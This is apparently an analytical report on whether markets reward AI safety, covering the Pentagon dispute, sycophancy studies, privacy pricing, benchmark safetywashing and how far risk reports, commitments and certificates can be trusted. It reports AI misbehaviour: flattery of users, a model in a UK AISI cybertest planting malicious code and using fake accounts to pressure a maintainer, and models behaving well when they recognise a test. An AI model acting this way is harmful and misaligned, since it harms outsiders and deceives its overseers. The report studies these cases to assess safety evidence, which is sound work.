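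Claude seems to have kept some of its new users. At the end of May it had 245 million monthly users and about 10% of the market. Fortune (2026) reports that 13% of Claude's users paid for a subscription, a higher share than for any rival. The boycott probably helped Claude more than it hurt ChatGPT, since even a small fraction of ChatGPT's users could be a large gain for Claude.

### A stance, a news story or a safer product

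The people who switched were reacting to news about a contract. Neither chatbot had become safer or more dangerous to use that weekend. Amodei did publicly give a safety reason for refusing the Pentagon's terms, saying that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But he was talking about every company's models, including his own, so his reason gave nobody grounds to think Claude was safer than ChatGPT.

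Users could not easily compare the two companies' positions either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the new deal also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* likewise describes the limits in OpenAI's deal as similar to Anthropic's. If that is right, users boycotted one company over terms close to those that made the other popular. Like most kinds of safety, the strength of these limits was a credence quality, because ChatGPT users had no way to find out how well either set would hold on a classified military network.

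Publicity probably explains part of Claude's success. The app rose from 124th in Apple's store on January 28 to the top ten in mid-February, after Anthropic ran Super Bowl adverts mocking OpenAI's decision to put adverts in ChatGPT. The web-traffic company Similarweb estimated that Claude's US downloads in the week of the dispute were about 20 times their January level, but cautioned that other factors may have contributed. Even Gemini's US downloads rose by 9% as the dispute peaked, compared with an average daily rise of 2% over the previous month.

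Some users had political motives. Axios found people on social media who cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump. Others accused OpenAI of opportunism because Altman had backed Anthropic's position before signing the deal that Anthropic had turned down.

Still, Anthropic's refusal was a better signal than an advert. Spence's condition was that a signal must be harder for bad sellers to send than for good ones. Refusing the Pentagon meant losing a large contract and angering the government, and a company that did not mind its models being used for surveillance would have had much less reason to accept that. The refusal was therefore good evidence of what Anthropic would not sell, though it was poor evidence of how Claude would behave in a conversation.

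The boycott also suggests that some customers care about harm to other people, since most of those who might die in a war fought with autonomous weapons are not ChatGPT subscribers. But switching from one free app to another takes almost no effort or money, so the boycott doesn't show how much of either these users would give up to protect a stranger.

### Whether people like a chatbot that flatters them

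A stance is easy to see from outside, but users can judge some of a chatbot's behaviour only by talking to it, including how readily it agrees with them. AI researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. It can do harm when, for example, someone who has treated a friend badly asks a chatbot for advice and hears that they did nothing wrong.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In one test on online forum posts, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

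They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, participants read about a conflict and saw either a flattering or a non-flattering AI reply. In the second, each participant described a conflict from their own life and discussed it for eight rounds with one of the two kinds of AI. People who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In both experiments, people rated the flattering AI's answers 9% higher in quality.

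Each participant saw only one version, so none of them chose between a flattering adviser and a franker one. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal problem with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, in random order and without labels. They then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to, and 54.6% picked the flattering one. About a third would have picked it if participants had no preference.

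People who chose the flattering AI tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said its advice was objective. Each conversation lasted only three turns, so people had time to feel understood but little chance to find out whether the advice was any good.

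In a separate three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people assigned to the flattering AI became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people assigned to the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Users would find it very hard to notice such a small difference, let alone trace it to a chatbot.

### Whether the market rewards more flattery

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found little sign that AI companies could win customers by making their chatbots ever more flattering, although the results above suggest they could. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more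 flattering.

The ordinary chatbot was already flattering. Of the arguments it raised, 62% supported the way the participant was leaning, compared with 77% for the more flattering version. Participants rated the more flattering version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, although that difference could be due to chance. The underlying model mattered more to participants, who were 5.6 percentage points more likely to choose the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 than on the older GPT-4o.

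Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's view than against it, but the models had not become significantly more flattering since 2024. The companies may already have found roughly the amount of flattery users like best.

The study also gives reason to doubt that ordinary flattery does much harm. Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the reverse. On questions with a right answer, the chatbot made participants more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to take their side and allow for it, much as Milgrom's buyers assume that a salesman is leaving out the bad news. The more flattering version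 removed the benefit, but it did not push people further apart than deciding alone did.

These were mostly economic decisions, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more damage when someone's identity is involved, as in politics or a quarrel. Even there the evidence is mixed. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users did not blame the other person in a conflict more after one conversation with a flattering AI than after one with a neutral AI.

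Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested an ordinary model and three versions of it instructed to be objective, mildly flattering or very flattering. A simulated user kept pressing each one to accept a wrong answer. The objective version ended up correct 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60%, the mildly flattering one 45% and the very flattering one 9%.

They then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the four versions. The objective version got the lowest ratings. Participants rated their satisfaction with it at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, and found it less respectful and less trustworthy. Neither flattering version did significantly better than the ordinary one.

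The four studies seem to disagree mainly because they compare different things.

| Study | What people discussed | Versions compared | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Conflicts with other people | Flattering and non-flattering | Flattering |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal problems | Flattering, neutral and challenging | Flattering |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Decisions, many with money at stake | Ordinary and more flattering | Ordinary, by a small margin |
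| Naveed and Fain | Policy questions | Objective, ordinary and two flattering versions | Any of the others over the objective one |

Cheng and colleagues built their flattering AI to endorse users about as often as commercial chatbots do. Ibrahim and colleagues made their neutral AI by removing the approving language that models normally produce. Both teams were therefore testing whether people would accept less flattery than they get today, and most would not. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people did not want more flattery than they get today. Naveed and Fain's results agree with both findings.

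So customers give companies little reason to make chatbots more flattering, but they may punish a company that makes its chatbot less flattering. If today's level of flattery does harm, competition for users is unlikely to reduce it.

It is less clear that users dislike accuracy itself. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in separate tests, so their participants never saw how often each version gave in to a false claim. The objective version may also have had a colder tone. Participants might have rated it higher if it had disagreed warmly or displayed its accuracy score. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness most often as a value they wanted from AI. A person can sincerely want a truthful chatbot and still enjoy a flattering one more, because its errors aren't obvious during the conversation.

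### What people will pay for a guarantee

Ratings and app downloads cost users nothing, but in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) asked people to pay for protection with money they could otherwise keep. In a simulated online shop, 610 participants chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins (50 coins were worth a dollar) and one worth 35 coins that an AI system had tailored to them.

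To get the better basket, participants had to hand over personal data, which might leak to a seller. If it leaked, the seller would raise its price by 30 coins. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. For comparison, a third of the participants faced a lottery that could cost them the same amount without any leak.

When participants knew the exact chance, about half used the AI, whether the risk was a leak or a lottery. When the chance was vague, 56% of the lottery group used it, but only 42% did when their preference data could leak and 34% when details such as age and income could. A vague privacy risk therefore put people off more than a known one, and real AI users almost never know the exact chance of a leak.

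Erlei and colleagues then invited participants to bid for a privacy label that would reduce the risk to zero in a second round. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. Bids did not affect the price, so participants did best by bidding what the label was worth to them.

The tailored basket was worth 15 coins more than the standard one, which carried no risk, so bidding more than 15 coins made no financial sense. People who had used the AI in the first round still bid 17.7 coins on average, while those who had avoided it bid 13.6. The expected loss was 9 coins (a 30% risk of losing 30), so the AI users bid about twice that to avoid the risk.

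The bids may not have had much to do with privacy itself, which makes this result less encouraging for anyone hoping to sell it. Bids were about the same in the lottery group, where participants were paying only to avoid a possible surcharge. Most people seem to have been paying for certainty. Participants could also bid anything from 0 to 30 coins, so random bids would have averaged 15 too.

The label guaranteed that no leak would happen, which no AI company can do. Erlei and colleagues point out that real privacy labels often misdescribe what companies do, as studies of app-store labels found. In the experiment, a label that only halved the chance of a leak would have been worth 4.5 coins to somebody who cared only about the money, and less to somebody who doubted it would reduce the risk that much. Field experiments that Erlei and colleagues cite found that many shoppers would not pay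 even a modest amount extra for better privacy. The difference between those results and the experiment's may come partly from how much the buyers believed the promise.

### Why a business might pay for a safer model

A business that builds a chatbot into its service has more to lose from the model's mistakes than a person chatting at home. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of a travel agency, which may lose customers or face a fine if its chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

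Tsoy models a market in which one AI company (the provider) supplies several competing businesses (the deployers). They act in the following order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making its model safer.
2. Each deployer negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each deployer decides how much to spend on further safety training for its own use.
4. The deployers compete for customers.

Only the deployers pay when an accident happens. The provider benefits from safety indirectly, because deployers will pay a higher fee for a safer model that saves them money.

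Safety training in the model consists of collecting data. Let *n* be the amount the provider collects and *k* the amount one deployer adds. The provider's general data are less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own, and the model captures this by raising *n* to a power below 1. If that power is ½, and accidents halve whenever useful data double, a deployer's accident costs for each unit it sells are

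*b*/(*k* + √*n*),

where *b* reflects how expensive accidents are. The deployer adds data until the next item would cost more than it saves.

Suppose that point comes when *k* + √*n* reaches 100. If the provider raises its contribution from 40 to 70, the deployer cuts its own from 60 to 30, and the chatbot is no safer. The chatbot becomes safer only once the provider's contribution alone exceeds 100.

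Competition leads the deployers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from the others. It counts those customers as a gain, although they have only moved within the industry. With five deployers selling moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that an agency that would stop spending on safety at 100 when deciding alone would stop at about 65 if all five were maximising their joint profit.

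A level of safety that is too high to maximize industry profit could still be too low for the public, because industry profit counts customers' injuries and losses only where they cost a company money. Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds what customers gain from the service, but it also leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to them. More competition does not always increase safety, because adding deployers reduces what each one earns and therefore how much each finds worth spending on safety.

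The provider does too little safety work because it has already paid for that work by the time it negotiates fees, and each deployer then bargains for a share of the benefit. In one case, a provider that keeps half of the benefit under a subscription fee supplies 30 units of useful data, when 60 would be best for the industry. The amount of data it has to collect rises with the square of the useful data, so it collects only about a quarter as much as it should. The deployers would all gain if they paid it to do more, but each negotiates separately and none has a reason to pay for the others.

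In this example, the deployers make up the difference by adding 70 units instead of 40. The chatbot is just as safe but costs more, because five agencies each repeat work that the provider could have done once. The provider's underinvestment would be more dangerous for deployers that cannot train a model themselves and have to rely on the provider's.

Tsoy's model gives some reason to expect businesses to demand real safety, at least against mistakes that cost them money. But it leaves out theatre, because it assumes that all safety spending reduces accidents and that everyone can see how safe an AI model is before agreeing on a fee. Actual buyers have to rely on their own tests and on the safety reports and certificates that AI companies supply. If they cannot tell a safer AI model from a well-presented one, Akerlof's problem returns, and the provider has even less reason to invest in safety.

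Tsoy's model also excludes catastrophic risks. It covers mistakes such as insults and bad advice, which become steadily rarer with more training data and for which the deployer bears the losses. A travel agency has no reason to pay a higher fee to stop somebody elsewhere from using the same AI system to attack a hospital's computers.

### What business buyers ask for

Business customers commonly ask for auditors' reports and insurance. Both fit this pattern because they mainly protect the buyer against a leak or a lawsuit.

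The Pentagon asked for fewer restrictions. Altman said that the department already reflected OpenAI's limits in its law and policy, so the dispute may have been less about whether to allow mass surveillance than about who should decide. Either way, a customer with up to $200 million to spend left a company that insisted on its own limits. Until the dispute, Anthropic had been the only company of its kind approved for use in classified military systems. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the department had almost finished replacing it.

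The loss does not mean that caution is bad for business in general. 9to5Mac notes that Anthropic had spent years selling mainly to companies and software developers and publishing research that built its reputation for responsibility. Some of those customers may have chosen it partly for that reputation. But Axios credited its rapid growth among businesses to several new products, which came out before the dispute. Even if more companies bought Claude after February, we could not tell from their purchases alone whether they wanted a safer model or a more useful one.

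## What stands behind AI companies' safety claims

A business choosing an AI model can compare prices in minutes, but to compare safety it has to work through test scores, risk reports, public promises, certificates and rankings. AI companies write or pay for many of these, and outsiders who want to check them often need the company's permission to see the evidence.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

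A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with rules for scoring the answers. Researchers write many safety benchmarks, but an AI company often runs them on its own models, pays for the computing and decides which scores to publish. Outsiders can repeat a test if its questions are public, though a company can then train its models on similar questions.

Even an honest score may measure something other than safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for this problem by comparing safety scores with general ability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of skills such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They put the tests on a common scale and combined each model's results into one capability score,

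*C* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂.

Each *z* is the model's result on one test, and the weights *w* are those that best separate the models. This single score captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 tests.

They then ranked the models twice, by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings matched. With *m* models and no ties, the match is

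1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*m*³ − *m*),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order except that the top two swap places, the match is 90%. If the order is completely reversed, it is −100%.

Ren and colleagues found that two popular benchmarks developers used to measure alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want, correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which an AI model grades the answers, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the answer they prefer. The 12 capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, and Ren and colleagues counted only correlations below 40% as low. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher alignment score as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

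A safety score that closely tracks a model's general capability can still be useful, because a more capable model may well cause fewer accidents. But a buyer cannot tell from it whether the company did any safety work. A crash rating that mostly reflected a car's weight would have the same weakness, since buyers could learn something about their own risk from it but almost nothing about the engineering. A low correlation with capability does not guarantee a good test either, because a badly designed test might not correlate with anything.

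The models in that study are now several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The method still works, and Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark should report how closely its scores track capability.

### How often a model guesses

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures one safety-related quality separately from general knowledge. Its AA-Omniscience test asks models factual questions. When a model fails to answer correctly, it has either guessed or admitted that it did not know. The hallucination rate that the firm publishes is the share of these failures that were guesses.

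In November 2026 Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The first two models ran at maximum effort and Carbon ran on its "high" setting, so the comparison is not perfectly even, but gaps this large would matter to a law firm or a hospital.

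The rate differs from the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on half of the rest, giving 15 wrong answers. Another answers only 40 correctly but guesses wrong on a tenth of the rest, so it gives six wrong answers and declines 54 questions. The second model both misleads and helps users less often. A company could lower its rate by training a model to decline more questions, but buyers would notice the drop in correct answers.

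This is a good signal for a danger that falls mainly on the customer, but it is easy to overlook. Astra had the highest rate of these four, yet it came second in the firm's overall ranking of models.

### When a model recognises the test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, so taxpayers fund its tests. In July 2026 it was measuring the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

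In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software other people rely on. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the episode for AISI in a simulation. A model on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run, even though it usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three runs out of 25. Mythos 5 would have scored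 far too well on a benchmark that tested only whether it called such an attack wrong.

The same team built 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read the models' written reasoning to find out why the models didn't try in the other runs.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
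|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

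Two models scored zero, the best possible result, but one of them, GPT-5.5, mostly gave up because it expected to fail. A more able model that decided the same way might go ahead, and OpenAI's models did attempt more attacks with each new version. Greater ability can therefore worsen the score on this test, whereas safetywashing depends on scores that improve with ability.

Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, but the newer ones were also much more likely to raise the possibility that AISI was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the improvement came from training and how much from recognising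 the test.

Suppose a model behaves well in all 100 tests it is given. If it never suspects it is being tested, the testers can be 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than about 3% of similar situations. But if it recognises 95 of the tests and behaves well for that reason, only the other five are evidence about ordinary use. From five good results, the testers can be 95% confident only that it would misbehave less than about 45% of the time.

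Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model may attack a target it believes is imaginary more freely than a real person. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results were fabricated, so its 32% figure is hard to interpret. But Mythos 5 reasoned its way to a similar belief about a real maintainer, often on poor evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says it is in a simulation.

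When Toyota strengthened only the side of the RAV4 that the crash test hit, drivers still benefited, because the cars on sale had the same stronger structure. An AI model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test is more like the Volkswagen diesels that American regulators exposed in 2015. Their software recognised emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls only during them.

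Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI company could produce the same effect by accident if its training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can't easily tell whether companies have trained their models to game alignment benchmarks. Bengio and colleagues found that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, and that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed as a result.

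### What a risk report can establish

Some AI companies publish long reports on the dangers of their models. Each company writes and pays for its own report and chooses most of the evidence. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe. They published the report in October 2025 with two reviews, one by Anthropic's staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

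By August 2026 Anthropic's risk report had grown to 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment (a model acting against its makers' intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers it uses against chemical and biological misuse. *Anthropic Risk Report*, another commentary, highlights a case in which AI agents had unrestricted, unmonitored access to sensitive resources.

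Admissions like these make a report more believable, because a company writing only to impress customers would leave them out. They also carry a commercial risk. A buyer who sees a long list of faults from one company and none from a rival may decide that the rival is safer, much as buyers of the Jeep Patriot seem to have overlooked its missing safety award.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think the company's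 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A "low" risk rating may reflect a model's limited capabilities rather than good safeguards, and a customer who sees only the rating would miss this. A car that cannot go faster than 10 miles an hour will kill very few people even if its brakes are bad. Similarly, weak safeguards may do little harm until a company releases a more capable model, which AI companies do several times a year.

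The reviewers also described their review as fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto what they wrote, whereas carmakers can't veto IIHS crash ratings. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only small changes after its comments.

Anthropic has since given METR better access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

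An AI company can still redact an outside assessment of its work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to keep the details from helping other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern on this subject. But readers cannot follow METR's reasoning without that evidence, so they have to trust its judgement.

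The extra access produced a sharper finding. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Reviews can also change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that the same section of an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A better argument in a report does not by itself make a model safer, though writing one may show the company where its evidence is weak.

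*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Anthropic's control over access is the more serious problem. METR's published criticisms suggest that friendships have not silenced it, but a reviewer that needs a company's permission to do its work has a reason to avoid upsetting that company.

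A more basic problem, according to Cotra, is that AI companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. An engineer can check whether a car's door stayed shut in a crash, but there is no agreed way to measure "low risk." Two careful reviewers could therefore read the same 186 pages and disagree about whether the company had justified that claim.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report publicly on their limits. The commitments came with no penalties, and the government set up no system to check whether companies kept them.

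Wang, Huang and colleagues did some of this checking in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025). They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and searched for evidence on each of the 16 companies. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

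Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without its maker's safeguards. The average score for this commitment was 17%, and 11 companies got zero.

Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Companies may have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private, and in most cases they had never promised to publish such details. Some of the 11 did little model development, so the commitment hardly suited them.

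A company could also score too high by describing its existing work in a blog post, which would be surface effort if nothing else changed. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places. They may have done more to keep their promises, or they may just have more staff to write about it. The scores are best read as a measure of how much evidence each company had made public.

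### How two safety policies changed

Companies also write their own rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Until late 2025, it applied mainly to serious misuse by people. Bowman and colleagues wrote their pilot report partly to practice for duties that might come later.

Version 3 of the policy dropped Anthropic's central promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance that the risk was under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers an exchange about this change between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker document, a "frontier compliance framework", with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally.

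Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it stays among the leaders. He also listed safety measures that had lost the company money or favour over the past year, including strict biological safeguards and its support for a California law on frontier AI when such laws were unpopular.

By Spence's condition, a policy that a company can rewrite is weak evidence, because a careless one could publish the same words. Biological safeguards are harder to imitate without losing money, because they block some paying customers' legitimate requests. Amodei's list is therefore better evidence of the company's intentions than the policy is. But it doesn't resolve Calvin's complaint, because past sacrifices don't commit Anthropic to stopping in future.

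Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, as well as changes to how the company handles redaction and review. Thresholds may need correcting as knowledge improves. But when a company changes a threshold in the same report where it measures how close its models are to it, readers who compare this year's rating with last year's may be comparing results from two different tests.

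OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework, which it revised in April 2025. The new version allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would change the risks everyone faced. It promised to confirm that the risks had changed before relaxing anything, announce any change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and said it would handle that risk through other policies.

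Cotra notes that in 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models broke out of their limits, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. So a company may act more cautiously than its written policy requires, just as it may fail to follow a strict one, and a customer can't tell from the policy alone which to expect.

Both companies want to be able to respond to competitors, because a company that stops alone bears all the losses and leaves the public exposed to its rivals' models.

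### Certificates for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A company that wants the certificate pays an outside certifier to check whether it has put people in charge of AI risks, assesses the effects of its systems and corrects the problems it finds. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned the certificate.

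Such a certificate can help a buyer dealing with an unfamiliar supplier. To get one, a company with no procedures would have to create some, and a few might prevent accidents. But the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A company could follow every procedure, decide that a serious risk was acceptable, release the model and keep its certificate. Nobody could have learned from the certificate whether Mythos 5 was likely to attack a stranger's software project.

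The certifier also has the usual reason to be lenient with a paying client. A customer who sees only the certificate cannot tell how thorough the audit was, which was also the complaint in the unproven accusations against Delve.

### Ranking the companies

An outside ranking avoids the problem of companies paying their own assessors. The Future of Life Institute, a donation-funded nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the July 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded seven companies using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic came first with a C+. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is at least as capable as people.

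Buyers can see from these grades that the best company may still be far from good enough, which a simple ranking would hide. But the panel could judge only what it could see, so its grades share some of the weakness of Wang and colleagues' scores. A company may lose marks because it discloses nothing, or gain them because its policy team writes well. The experts also have to decide how much each topic counts. OpenAI came first in the study of White House pledges and Anthropic came first in the index, so each company could advertise a first place.

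Neither ranking measures whether companies with higher scores later have fewer serious incidents. Police records made that comparison possible for crash ratings, but AI companies often hold their own incident records.

| Signal | Who produces it | Who pays | What somebody checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's benchmark scores | The company, often with tests that researchers wrote | Mainly the company | Behaviour on a fixed set of tasks | Gains that come only from ability, and models that recognise the test |
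| Hallucination rate | Artificial Analysis | The firm | How often a model guesses when it does not know | Errors outside factual questions, and harm to third parties |
| Government safety tests | AISI | Taxpayers | Behaviour in simulated tasks | Dangers outside those tasks, and models that recognise the test |
| Risk report | The company | The company | METR reviews parts of Anthropic's reports | Evidence that the company withholds or never collected |
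| Voluntary commitments and safety policies | The company, sometimes with a government | The company | Researchers compare some promises with public documents | Private practice, and promises that the company later rewrites |
| ISO 42001 certificate | A certifier | The company | Management procedures | Whether the models are dangerous |
| Ranking of companies | Researchers or campaign groups | Universities or donors | Mostly public documents, sometimes a questionnaire | Anything the companies do not disclose |

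## Designing AI safety ratings that buyers could rely on

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) buys cars from dealers for its crash tests, chooses the tests and publishes the results without the carmaker's permission. No rating of frontier AI yet has all three of these features. Other industries have shown how to build a reliable rating, but AI models differ from cars, kitchens and factories in ways that make several of the usual methods less effective.

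### Choosing the tester and letting it in

The Gujarat trial is the best evidence that the company under test should not choose its tester or pay them directly. AI companies could pay into a common fund, an outside body could assign the testers, and a second team could repeat some of the measurements.

The small number of frontier AI companies makes this harder. Gujarat's auditors had hundreds of factories to work for. An auditor with five equal clients loses a fifth of its income if one leaves, while an auditor with 500 loses 0.2%. Random assignment also achieves little if only two or three teams can do the work. Engineers can remeasure a chimney's smoke with standard equipment, but two teams testing whether a model deceives people may disagree simply because they used different methods.

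A tester can buy access to a public chatbot as easily as IIHS buys a car. But danger can also come from a company's internal tests, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, and a tester can't see those without the company's permission or a law that requires access.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that testers should also examine versions of a model with the safeguards switched off, to see what it could do if they failed. They suggest that testers record a statistical signature of the model they examined and compare it with the one customers use. Like buying a test car from a dealer, this would help ensure that the tested product is the same one customers get.

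### Keeping a rating accurate

IIHS found the weak passenger side of the Toyota RAV4 by running a test that carmakers had no reason to prepare for. Secret questions would likewise make it harder for an AI company to train its model for the rating. But testers usually have to send their questions to the company's computers, which can record them, so a question may no longer be secret after its first use.

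Brundage and colleagues propose secure environments where the company cannot watch the test. The group OpenMined has tried software for this with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small systems outside normal use. Even a perfect version would hide the questions only from the company, and the model might still recognise that it was being tested.

Testers also need to replace old tests, as IIHS did with its side test after 18 years. An AI test may need replacing every few months. Frequent changes make it hard to tell whether a model has improved since last year, so testers would have to run the old and new tests on the same models for a while.

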